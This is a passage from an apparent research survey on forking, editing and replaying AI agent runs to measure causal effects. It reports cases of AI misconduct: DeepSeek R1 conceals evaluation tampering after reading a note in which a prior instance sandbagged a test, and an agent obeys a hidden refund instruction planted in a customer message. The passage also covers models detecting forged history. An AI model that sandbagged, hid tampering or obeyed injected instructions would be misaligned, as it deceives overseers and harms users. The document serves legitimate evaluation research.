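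That result rules out length as the whole cause. But the invented rounds showed players who always cooperated, so cooperation may have risen because the betrayals were gone or because the model could copy the cooperation it saw. The effect of a history can also depend on whether the model reasons in writing. In the game that affected it most, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of cases with 80 rounds visible when it had to write out its reasoning, and in every case when it gave only its decision.

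In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". They then replayed the recorded user messages and had the model write its final answer again. In 264 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply, so the gain did not come from shortening the history.

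The same researchers' Turn Surgery method replaces one reply at a time and has the model rewrite its later replies. They applied it to 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, neutralising at least one reply improved the final score. On average, though, neutralising a reply made no difference for 57.6% of the replies tested in a conversation and lowered the score for 10.8%.

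The 63.7% probably overstates how much single replies matter. The researchers selected conversations that went badly, tried about six edits on each, and compared the results with the original poor score rather than with an unedited rerun. If an unedited rerun had a one in ten chance of succeeding, six reruns would include at least one success 47% of the time. The researchers also repeated the edit with the largest effect in 60 conversations, using the setting meant to minimise randomness, and the direction of the result stayed the same across all three runs in only 43 conversations.

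Turn Surgery also assumes that the user would have written the same messages whatever the model had replied. A real user might have responded differently, just as a real environment would have changed if the agent had taken different actions.

### Direct and total effects

This difference between changing what the agent sees and changing what happened has a standard description. Let $Y(h,s)$ be the success rate of continuations with history $h$ and environment state $s$. The original run has history $h_0$ and state $s_0$. If some earlier event had gone differently, the run would instead have had $h_1$ and $s_1$. The direct effect of the history is

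$$Y(h_1,s_0)-Y(h_0,s_0),$$

and the total effect of the event is

$$Y(h_1,s_1)-Y(h_0,s_0).$$

A researcher measures the direct effect by editing the history and leaving the environment alone. To measure the total effect, the researcher either forks the run from before the event and lets its consequences unfold, or adds an arm in which both the history and the environment are changed to match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that after an error has changed the environment, pairing a repaired history with the damaged environment creates a situation that would not normally occur.

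An AppWorld experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues shows how much the total and direct effects can differ. They tested success and failure messages both with and without the database write. When the write was absent, changing the message from failure to success lowered task completion by 16.9 points. Adding the write while keeping the success message raised it by 20.4 points. The total effect of a successful write was therefore a gain of about 3.5 points, although the direct effect of its message was a large loss.

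The direct effect also depends on the environment the researcher holds fixed. When the write was present, the same success message helped the agent instead of hurting it. Of eight models from four companies, six showed a clear interaction in this direction. However, the two messages differed in wording as well as in truth, and only the failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed.

### When the history contradicts the world

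In one arm of the web-service example, the history shows a failed attempt to create the database, although the database exists. The agent will probably run the creation command again and get an error because the name is already in use. It might then choose another name, delete the database and start over, or conclude that its history is unreliable. If it deleted the database, it would only be clearing up a contradiction that the researcher had created, though the deletion would look like a determined attempt to reach its goal another way.

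A repaired history can cause the opposite mistake, leading an observer to wrongly decide that the agent can't or won't find another way. Suppose the agent wrote the wrong database password into a settings file at step 25. If the researcher corrects the recorded command but not the file, the service keeps failing, and the agent has no reason to look at the password again.

Both problems appeared on AppWorld. When a write had added a row to a database but the message in the history falsely reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of continuations, compared with 4% when the message correctly reported success. When the message falsely reported success, the two main models sent the request again in 53% of continuations, compared with 10% when the write was present. They often discovered the missing write, but still completed fewer tasks than when the message accurately reported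 the failure.

In a second experiment, the same team kept the environment fixed and varied only the history. They restored 319 saved states in which an agent had already entered a wrong value on the grid-filling benchmark. Two models then continued from each state under four histories, and the researchers scored the next two or three squares that still needed a correct value.

| History | Squares correct at the end |
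|---|---|
| As saved, apart from padding | 50.1% |
| Neutral note added | 50.6% |
| Truthful note added, naming the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Agent's own action rewritten as if it had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

Both the truthful note and the rewritten action contained the correct value, so an agent that copied what it saw would have gained from either. Yet the agent did worse with the rewritten action than with the untouched history. The rewritten square accounted for 2.3 points of the loss and the other squares for 4.1. The agent may have taken the rewritten square as finished and not returned to it, but that wouldn't explain the loss on the other squares, for which Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation.

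The two edits also differed in their apparent source, since the note arrived as a user message and the false entry appeared as the agent's own action. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that some models examine outside claims more critically than their own, which might favour the note even if both edits were equally true. Testing a false note and a truthful correction in the agent's own words would separate the effect of truth from that of source, but the researchers ran neither test. Also, 71% of the continuations used all the steps they were allowed, so part of the difference in results may come from running out of steps.

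### Old information and missing information

A contradiction can also arise when a tool result is out of date. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A quarter of the way through each run, they replaced one observation before it reached the agent, Qwen3-14B, without changing the environment. In some runs the agent received an earlier observation instead, and in others it received a message that the observation was unavailable.

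On 75 test tasks, the agent succeeded 81.3% of the time with the correct observation and 72.0% with none. With an observation from one action earlier, it succeeded 68.0% of the time, and with one from two actions earlier, 60.0%. Old observations lowered the success rate more than missing ones did, perhaps because an agent that receives nothing is more likely to look again. For the web service, a stale file listing could hurt an agent's performance more than a command that returns nothing.

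The researchers then used deterministic replay to split runs at a common point and let one branch observe its surroundings again. In 106 tasks where the agent had an observation from two actions earlier, observing again turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The net gain of 6.6 points was not statistically significant, and it does not show that 27 outcomes changed. When the agent already had correct observations, observing again turned two failures into successes and six successes into failures.

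In a separate set of tasks, the fresh look rescued ten runs. The researchers repeated the test but hid what it showed from the agent, and eight of those ten runs still succeeded. Most of the rescues didn't depend on the new information. Adding a step to the history was enough to make the agent act differently, so a researcher who inserts a meaningful message also needs to test an empty one.

### Whether the agent notices

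An agent that recognises a forged past may disown it, become cautious or suspect a test. Its behaviour would then be poor evidence of how it responds to a real past. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models trivial questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then wrote text arguing for the other choice and inserted it into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Later they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its text.

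Their main score, balanced accuracy, averages the share of forged text that a model detects and the share of genuine text that it correctly claims. Guessing gives 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%, depending on where the insertion was. It never flagged genuine text in this test, so those scores mean it detected about 9% to 35% of the forgeries. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. Warning models about insertions also raised detection but led to more false alarms.

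A model can resist a forgery without flagging it. In 28% of cases where the insertion was an earlier turn, Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference without flagging the text. When the insertion was the start of its answer, it flagged the text but still went along with it in 28% of cases. Flagging and resisting seem to depend on different cues. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they resisted it.

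Results were less orderly for longer agent logs. When the inserted history described serious misconduct, Opus 4.5 disowned it 88% of the time, but there were no genuine transcripts of this kind to show how often it would disown its own. On coding runs, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Some other models were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. In one set of logs, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that it hadn't written the text.

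To remove such clues, Wang and colleagues tested 14 models on the same conversations, in which they had replaced some turns. Opus 4.6 was best at ranking replaced turns as more suspicious than original ones, scoring 0.80 where chance is 0.5. But when the researchers only asked for a continuation, models almost never mentioned the replaced turn. So if an agent in a forked run doesn't mention a forged turn, that is little evidence that it failed to notice.

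Forged text may also affect a model that reports nothing. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely a model spreads its predictions for the next piece of text. If it gives option $v$ the probability $p_v$, the spread, or entropy, is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v.$$

Models trained to act as assistants had three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on text from elsewhere. Each of five models also had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's answers to the same questions. The gap was close to zero in the smallest models and grew with size. Models could also explicitly report inserted text, but apparently through a different internal mechanism, so asking a model about insertions wouldn't reveal the entropy effect.

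Asvin G. and Lindsey studied open-weight models in conversation, so their figures may not hold for agents. If the effect does carry over, writing a plan for an agent in a researcher's own words could make the agent's next steps more varied. The agent might then try new routes more often than it does in the unchanged fork, which would look like flexible pursuit of a goal.

### Acting in keeping with a constructed past

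An agent may also accept a constructed past so fully that it tries to act consistently with it. DeepSeek R1 did this in one of Singh and Kroiz's cases. They gave several models an easy maths test and asked them to report anything suspicious about it. The models found a notes file, supposedly from a previous instance of the same model. In it, the earlier instance said it had made the questions easy in order to prevent an accurate assessment of models for use in autonomous weapons, and it had reported nothing suspicious.

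R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the file instead attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer, the rate fell to 7.4%. The other models' rates fell by at most half. In its reasoning, R1 questioned whether the note was valid about as often in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), so greater trust in the previous instance does not by itself explain the difference. R1 often reasoned that it was the same model and so should act the same way.

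Singh and Kroiz tested whether this reasoning mattered by resampling sentences about the previous instance until R1 wrote something else. The rate of concealment fell to 33.0%. When the previous instance's stated purpose was fun, R1 hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs. Removing a line from the note saying the previous instance hoped R1 would understand its choice also lowered the rate substantially.

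The constructed past in this case was a file that R1 read during a fresh run, not forged turns in its own history, but the same pull towards consistency could distort a fork. Suppose a researcher writes a turn in which the agent promises to get the acceptance check to pass by any available route, and the agent then builds the package from source. It may be trying to pass the check, or keeping a promise it never made. An arm that attributes the same plan to a colleague who worked on the service earlier would help separate these explanations. If the agent reroutes much less often in that arm, consistency with its own supposed past was part of the reason.

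### Editing without forging the agent's words

Experimenters can't edit all of an agent's history. For example, Anthropic's servers reject signed reasoning blocks that have been changed. Wang and colleagues couldn't insert reasoning into some closed models at all, so they turned the real reasoning off and put imitation reasoning in the visible answer, which they acknowledge is not equivalent. Singh and Kroiz worked with open-weight models partly because closed ones allow fewer methods.

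A researcher can get around this limit by forking earlier. In the web-service run, they could fork just after the command that creates the database and change the command's result before the agent has written any reasoning about it. By step 40, several blocks of locked reasoning might mention the database and contradict the changed result. Forking earlier avoids that conflict, but it also removes the half-finished work that made step 40 interesting.

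Researchers can avoid forging the agent's words by sampling alternatives from the model itself. To give the agent a different plan, they can return to the step where it wrote the original and sample until it writes another. The new plan is in the model's own style, and the model itself produced any reasoning behind it. This method only produces histories that the model might plausibly have written, and a rare plan may come with other unusual choices. If the agent has already acted on the original plan, researchers must also let it act on the new one. The comparison then measures the total effect of changing the plan, including the effects of the actions that followed from it.

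Editing tool results is often safer than editing the agent's words, because the agent doesn't expect tool results to sound like itself. The edited results still have to match the environment. Where possible, the researcher can change the environment instead, so that the tool's real output shows the change and no text has to be forged. For example, the researcher can delete the database and then run a command that lists the databases.

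An experiment that must edit the text also needs a sham edit, which changes the history in the same place and style without changing its meaning. Pakhomov and colleagues used a neutral note as their sham edit. In the grid-filling task, its effect was too small to distinguish from zero. On AppWorld, a similar note that contained no help with the task still raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 12.1.

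For the arm in which the database result reports a failure, a suitable sham would reword the original success message at about the same length. The difference in the agent's behavior between the sham and the unchanged fork shows the effect of tampering itself, and the difference between the sham and the false failure message shows how the agent responds to the reported failure.

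## Telling a reroute from chance

An agent that can't reach its package mirror might build the package from source, while in an unchanged fork it downloads the package as usual. Blocking the mirror may have caused the difference, but so may chance, because a language model rarely continues the same way twice from the same state. With more unchanged forks, the agent might have built from source in some of those too. A researcher therefore needs to know how much continuations vary when nothing has changed.

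### Why one state leads to many continuations

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

When the temperature setting $T$ is above zero, the software draws the next token at random with these probabilities. At zero, it takes the token with the highest score. The chosen token joins the history and affects every later probability, so one different word can lead to a different command and a different tool result.

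Fixing the random seed isn't always enough to repeat a reply. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain that the same seed gives the same text only if the model, its context, the sampling method and the computer's arithmetic also stay the same. Web pages can change even when the seed is fixed, and the seed usually doesn't control how a company's servers do arithmetic.

Those sums can differ even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A shared server groups requests from many users into batches, and the grouping affects the order. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this small difference can change which one ranks first. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 replies to one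 prompt at temperature zero and got 80 different ones. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens. When the lab used code that adds in the same order regardless of the batch, the 1,000 replies were identical.

That code slows a server down. In one *LLM-42* (2026) test, a single request that needed repeatable output forced its whole batch onto the slower code and cut the server's throughput by 56%. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found a cause of varying output other than batching. When requests were sent one at a time, a server's reuse of stored calculations for the earlier part of a prompt could still change the output. Forks may be prone to this because the server may have lost its stored calculations for the original run's history by the time the continuations start.

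Rounding has the most influence when the model is undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect of rounding was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. When an agent is choosing between a second mirror and a build from source, its token probabilities could well be in that range.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical prompts with identical seeds, and none of four comparable pairs of replies matched. With a model on a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched exactly. The hosted sample is very small, and the service may have ignored the seed without notice.

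### How soon runs diverge

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in coding agents on 500 real software issues whose fixes automated tests can check. They tested three models in two scaffolds, at the usual temperature and at zero, and ran each combination ten times on every issue, for a total of 60,000 runs. Every run started from the beginning rather than from a saved state.

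At the usual temperature, two runs of the model DeepSWE-preview on the same task typically diverged at the fifth token. At temperature zero, they typically diverged at the 56th. For Qwen3-32B, the median points of divergence were the 9th and 32nd tokens. For both models, the first difference came within the first 1% of the run.

In one pair of temperature-zero runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a change to the web framework Django, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests. If a researcher had blocked something in the first run only, the block would have appeared to cause the failure.

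An agent may often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so on 37.4% of tasks it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the spread of an agent's overall scores, which varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten repeats. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in the other scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a researcher who used it to get a cleaner comparison would be testing a weaker agent.

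### Exact replay or rates

A researcher can deal with this variation by trying to reproduce every random draw and rounding error, so that an unchanged fork repeats the original run exactly, or by running many continuations and comparing how often each outcome occurs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that the choice depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

A researcher needs exact replay to claim that a particular run would have passed if the mirror had been up. A claim about rates, such as that blocking the mirror lowers the pass rate by 20 points, requires repeated continuations and evidence that unchanged forks succeed about as often as live runs, within a margin set in advance.

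In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) distinguish asking what one particular text would have been after a change from asking what the change does in general. These questions belong to different levels of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. To answer the first, the researchers work out which random numbers could have produced the observed text, then reuse them after the change. This requires control of the model's sampler.

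A claim that an agent reroutes is usually a claim about how often it finds another way. Exact replay can make such a claim seem more certain than it is, because a result can repeat perfectly and still depend on an arbitrary random seed. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested seven agents against planted attacks, using whole runs without forks. When the Python program that ran the tests used the same seed, every repeat gave identical results. A new seed changed up to 17% of an agent's results, although it only affected the order in which the program listed the tools. The overall rate of successful attacks moved by at most 5 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out.

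### An unchanged fork for every changed one

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applies the comparison of rates to agents that handle refunds and stock for a simulated online retailer. In the benchmark's post-hoc track, a second model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one different action. The software re-executes the steps before the chosen one to rebuild the state, and checks that every tool result matches the recorded one byte for byte. It then carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue.

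The agent continues $k=5$ times after the new action, and five more times after its own original action. If $S_{\text{new}}$ and $S_{\text{own}}$ count the continuations in each group that complete the task, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{own}}}{k}.$$

If all five changed continuations succeed and one of the five unchanged ones does, the score is 0.8, or 80 percentage points. Subtracting the unchanged success rate removes the successes the agent would have had anyway and any effect of the restart itself.

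Subtracting the rate of chance successes can lower a score considerably. When Canale and Soulis returned to random steps of the failed runs and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Doing nothing would therefore have scored almost 28 points as a repair without the subtraction, but it scored −0.6 with it. The best of the 13 models they tested scored 51.3.

This comparison is most informative when the result is predictable without any change, so Canale and Soulis first screened their runs for consistency. They rewound each of 143 candidate runs to its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and continued it five times with the agent's original action. They kept runs that had originally failed if at most one of the five continuations succeeded, and runs that had originally succeeded if at least four did. This left 103 runs, and the post-hoc track uses the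 62 that had originally failed.

Five continuations make a rough filter, because a failed run with a true recovery chance of 30% would still pass 53% of the time. The failures that passed recovered in an average of 3.5% of calibration continuations, far below the 27.7% for continuations from random steps. Luck in the filter and the choice of step may each explain part of that gap. Canale and Soulis therefore ran new unchanged continuations from each step that a model chose.

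Even then, the result for a single run is noisy. In one failed run, the agent recovered in three of five unchanged continuations from step 42 and in one of five from step 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A rerouting test uses the same subtraction as ReplayRCA, but to measure how much an obstacle hurts rather than how much a better action helps. The calibration also applies. If the web-service agent passed its acceptance check in only 30% of unchanged forks from step 40, a failure after the mirror went down would be weak evidence that the outage caused it. It would be better to fork from a state where the unchanged agent nearly always succeeds, although the conclusions would then apply only to similar states.

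### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes five operations that a researcher can apply at a chosen step before letting the agent continue. The saved state is the prompt, the tool descriptions and the message history. The demonstrations use mock tools, so there is no real environment to restore.

| Operation | Example at step 40 of the web-service run |
|---|---|
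| Redraw the agent's action | The agent chooses its next command again |
| Force an action | The researcher makes the agent build the package from source |
| Replace a tool result | The download command appears to return an error |
| Edit the history | The user's request now appears as withdrawn |
| Swap the model | A different model takes over from this step |

None of these operations blocks the mirror. Replacing a tool result makes one download appear to fail, but if the tools were live, a retry would reach a working mirror.

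Redrawing the action changes nothing else, so it is equivalent to an unchanged fork. Shah uses it to look for the step that caused a failure. If the outcome often changes when the agent chooses again at a step, that step might be the cause. But the agent also chooses again at every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter when a later one decided the outcome.

Mahale uses a simulated four-step run to show how badly this can mislead. The first and third steps do nothing. The second retrieves a value that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the fourth is a tool call that copies this value with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of the two values. In the original run both values were 1, so the outcome was 1.

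| Redraw from | Average outcome | Change from the original run | Change due to this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (does nothing) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Step 2 (retrieval) | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Step 3 (does nothing) | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Step 4 (tool call) | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the third column, the first step looks exactly as important as the retrieval. The last column, a further calculation from Mahale's figures, compares redrawing from each step with keeping that step and redrawing only what follows. On this measure, both useless steps drop to zero. ReplayRCA's unchanged continuations work in much the same way, because they keep the agent's original action and redraw the rest.

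Shah instead takes the last step whose effect still has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Shah calls this the point of commitment, because after it the agent can no longer change the outcome by choosing again. In Shah's main example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The point of commitment is the step where the agent decides to obey, although the refund comes one step later.

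When Mahale applied the rule to 60 simulated runs of the four-step example, it selected the tool call every time. A method that selects the step with the largest effect, with later random draws held fixed, picked the retrieval in 52 of them. Mahale considers both results defensible, since the outcome became inevitable at the tool call but the retrieval was the choice that made the difference. The rule's result also depends on the number of continuations. With only a few, the interval around the tool call's 5-point effect would include zero, and the rule would stop at the retrieval.

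Redrawing also can't measure the effect of a choice the agent makes every time. If the agent tries the same mirror in every redraw at step 40, the measured effect is zero however much that choice matters. Mahale recommends reporting both the effect and how often the action changed.

Suppose a researcher tests for rerouting by editing a settings file at step 25 and letting the agent continue. The agent makes all its choices from step 26 onward again, so comparing the result with the original run would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of new random draws. The right comparison is another fork from step 25, continued without the edit.

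### Sharing random numbers across arms

If two arms use the same random numbers, luck affects both in similar ways and partly cancels when the researcher compares them. This works well with some samplers. In an example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the sampler draws A. If a change raises A's probability to 0.7, the same random numbers are certain to produce A again, whereas new ones would produce B 30% of the time.

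Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used this idea to compare models. If $X$ and $Y$ are the outcomes in the two arms, the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

The covariance between the two arms' outcomes is zero when they use separate random numbers, but positive when they share them and tend to succeed or fail together. A positive covariance makes the measured difference between their success rates vary less, without changing either arm's expected success rate. On three benchmarks, sharing random numbers reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusion by up to 75%. But those tests compared single answers, and two agent runs can diverge much more.

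In the web-service example, the histories differ as soon as the download fails in one arm, so the shared random numbers then apply to different probabilities. Mahale calculated that when 18% of the probability has moved between tokens, the best possible method picks the same token in both arms 82% of the time. If that rate held steady and each token were independent, ten tokens in a row would match only 14% of the time. The best method also needs the original run's token probabilities at each step, which takes extra computation.

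Simply reusing the same random numbers does worse. In Mahale's simulations, which used artificial probabilities rather than a language model's, it matched between 0.4% and 63% of tokens, and the lowest rate was for a vocabulary of 100,000.

An extra retry also shifts all the later steps in that arm, so the random numbers for one arm's database command might go to the other arm's second download. Mahale suggests tying each number to a step instead of to the order of calls, but the steps in the two arms may no longer correspond. For this reason, Shah leaves shared random numbers as an open problem.

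A separate step is to give every branch the same random draws from the environment. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026), this removed about 69% of the spread between a game-playing agent's branches.

A single pair of continuations wouldn't be enough even if they shared random numbers perfectly. In about one in ten of Mahale's four-step runs, the retrieval has no measurable effect under shared random numbers because the tool call reverses the retrieved value and the two contributions cancel, but the retrieval still matters in the rest.

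### The web service with 40 continuations per arm

Suppose a researcher runs 40 continuations in each of three arms from step 40, with separate random numbers, and gets these invented results.

| Arm | Passed the acceptance check | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged fork | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Mirror unreachable | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Mirror unreachable, request withdrawn | 4 of 40 | 10% |

Blocking the mirror lowered the pass rate by 20 points. An approximate 95% interval for a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with $n$ continuations in each arm, is

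$$(p_1-p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Here the square root is 0.094, so the interval runs from about 1.5 to 38.5 points. The block probably did some harm, but the data are consistent with anything from almost no harm to a very large amount. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small counts, gives a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

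With shared random numbers, the same totals could give a more precise estimate of the difference in pass rates. If 25 of the 40 matched pairs had passed in both arms, compared with about 22 expected by chance, the interval for that difference would narrow to between 6 and 34 points.

The 20-point drop doesn't measure how often the agent rerouted. All 26 successful runs in the blocked arm must have succeeded without the mirror, but some of the unchanged continuations may have done so too, and these can be counted from the log. If there were 3 among the 40, the share that succeeded without the mirror rose from 7.5% to 65%, and chance is very unlikely to explain an increase that large. If there were 24, the block had almost no effect on the agent's route.

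The researcher compares the two blocked arms to see how much the request mattered. Withdrawing the request lowered the pass rate by 55 percentage points, with an interval from about 37.5 to 72.5, so most of the rerouting depended on the request still standing. The 75-point gap between the unchanged fork and the withdrawn-request arm combines the effects of the block and the withdrawal.

Four continuations still passed the check after the user withdrew the request. The true rate is plausibly between 4% and 23%. These agents may have been trying to pass the check for its own sake, but they may also have overlooked the message. The researcher should read their logs before drawing a conclusion.

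### How many continuations are enough

Results from a handful of continuations are very imprecise. If $\hat p$ is the observed success rate in $n$ continuations and $z=1.96$, Wilson's 95% interval for the true rate is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

An agent that gets around a block in 4 of 5 continuations has an observed rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 96%, so the agent might reroute almost every time or fail more often than not.

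To plan an experiment, the researcher needs to choose the smallest difference worth detecting. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. With $\bar p$ for the average of the two rates, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

continuations. Telling a rate of 80% from one of 50% takes about 39 per arm. Telling 85% from 65%, as in the example, takes about 73. With 40 per arm, the researcher would detect that difference only a little more than half the time. Telling 85% from 75% takes about 250 per arm, which makes small effects expensive to study.

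Bjarnason and colleagues count runs that each cover all 500 tasks, so their numbers look much smaller. They estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, or 4,500 attempts, and that detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts.

### Forks of one run are not independent runs

The 40 continuations in each arm all start from one saved state, with the same half-written code, database and plan. They can show how the agent responds to the block from that state, but not how it usually responds, because another run might have reached step 40 with a design that hardly needs the package. Adding forks from this state makes the result for it more precise but adds no information about other runs.

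When results come from several runs, statisticians can estimate how many independent observations they are worth. If there are $N$ continuations in total, $m$ from each run, and the outcomes of two continuations from the same run have a correlation of $r$, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

When $r=0.2$, 400 continuations are equivalent to about 45 independent observations if they come from 10 runs with 40 forks each, and to 250 if they come from 100 runs with 4 forks each. A single run is never equivalent to more than 5, however many times the researcher forks it.

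Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose, but have not carried out, a design with 288 saved states from 144 tasks. Each state is continued three times in each arm, which gives 864 continuations per arm. Because they assume a correlation of about 0.2 within each task, they count these as only 400 to 550 independent observations. That would be enough to detect a difference of about 8 to 10 points.

Comparing arms within the same run helps, because anything that makes the whole run easy or hard affects both arms. But the effect of a change can vary from run to run. In ReplayRCA, the difference between two leading models' scores on the same failed run had a standard deviation of 33 points. Canale and Soulis estimate that detecting an average difference of 10 points between two such models would take about 84 failed runs, and detecting 5 points would take about 337. Extra continuations mattered much less.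 Using one continuation per arm instead of five changed a model's overall score by 3.2 points on average.

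## Whether the restored environment is the one that was saved

Comparing a blocked arm with an unchanged fork cancels any effect of the restart that both arms share equally, but it can't restore something the snapshot left out. If the snapshot of the web-service run at step 40 omits the database, every arm starts without it, even though the database still exists according to the history. The arm with the blocked mirror then tests how the agent handles a missing database and a blocked mirror at once. Researchers therefore need to know what their snapshots contain and to measure whether a restored copy behaves like the original.

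### What each kind of save keeps

Agents usually run their commands in a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine that separates them from the rest of the computer. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the common ways of saving a sandbox. The table combines this comparison with similar ones from *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and applies them to the web service.

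| Kind of save | Files | Running programs and their memory | What the web-service run loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | No | No | Everything except the history |
| Git commit or diff | Only files under version control | No | The running service, and the database if it is outside the repository |
| Disk copy or snapshot | Yes | No | The running service and anything it held only in memory |
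| Virtual machine's memory | Only if the researcher saves the disk too | Yes | The match between memory and disk |
| Disk and memory together | Yes | Yes | Changes on remote servers |

The restored memory and disk have to come from the same moment. A running program keeps open files, imported code and earlier results in memory, so if a researcher restores only the files, the program still holds contents that are no longer on the disk. Restoring only the program leaves it working with files that have changed since the save. DeltaBox avoids both problems by saving files and memory between actions, while the agent's process waits for its next command, and switching the files back before the process resumes.

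DeltaBox can keep many continuations inside one virtual machine. Each has its own process and its own view of the task's repository, but they share all files outside that repository, and DeltaBox doesn't save those. If the web service's database were stored outside the repository, deleting it in one continuation would delete it for the others.

Copying a running program can also produce a broken copy. The standard Unix operation for this, fork, copies only one of the program's threads, so a server that relies on background threads may crash or hang in the copy. If the agent then restarts the server, it is repairing a fault the researcher caused. TimeTravelContainer, built at NVIDIA, copies all of a container's processes, memory, files and internal network connections together. In its developers' test on a chip-layout tool, forked copies produced the same layouts, error reports and repair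 verdicts as freshly started ones.

Published comparisons of these products disagree about whether E2B, a commercial sandbox service, saves live memory. The TimeTravelContainer paper describes it as saving only files, while the other two list it as saving both files and memory. Dong and colleagues ran E2B on their own server and timed its memory snapshots, so their description is probably right for the version they ran.

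A complete save can still fail to load. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored copies of AppWorld's database files, the software kept using a version it had in memory and raised no error. They noticed only because they compared a fingerprint of the restored data with the original's.

### A database outside version control

Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, measured how a missing database can affect a resumed run. Graviet works at Daytona, a sandbox company whose snapshots the study used. They wrote a repair task whose final check needed a SQLite database stored outside the git repository. Partway through the task, they saved the whole machine, then gave new agents 200,000 tokens each to finish from one of three starting points.

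Agents that started from scratch and agents that received the saved code changes as a git diff each succeeded in 0 of 5 attempts. Agents that received the full snapshot succeeded in 4 of 5, using only 21,000 to 41,000 tokens. Five attempts per condition is very few (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.048 for 0 against 4), but the reason for the difference is clear, because the check needed the database and the diff didn't contain it. Graviet and Shah designed the task around that database, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary coding tasks depend on such files. On another task, where nearly all the progress was in the repository, agents that started from a git diff or from replayed commands succeeded on all four attempts.

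The one failure after a full restore had a different cause. The database was there, but the agent never applied the remaining migration (a change to the database's structure). It read the migration, started the server and declared the task finished.

### A restored machine without its history

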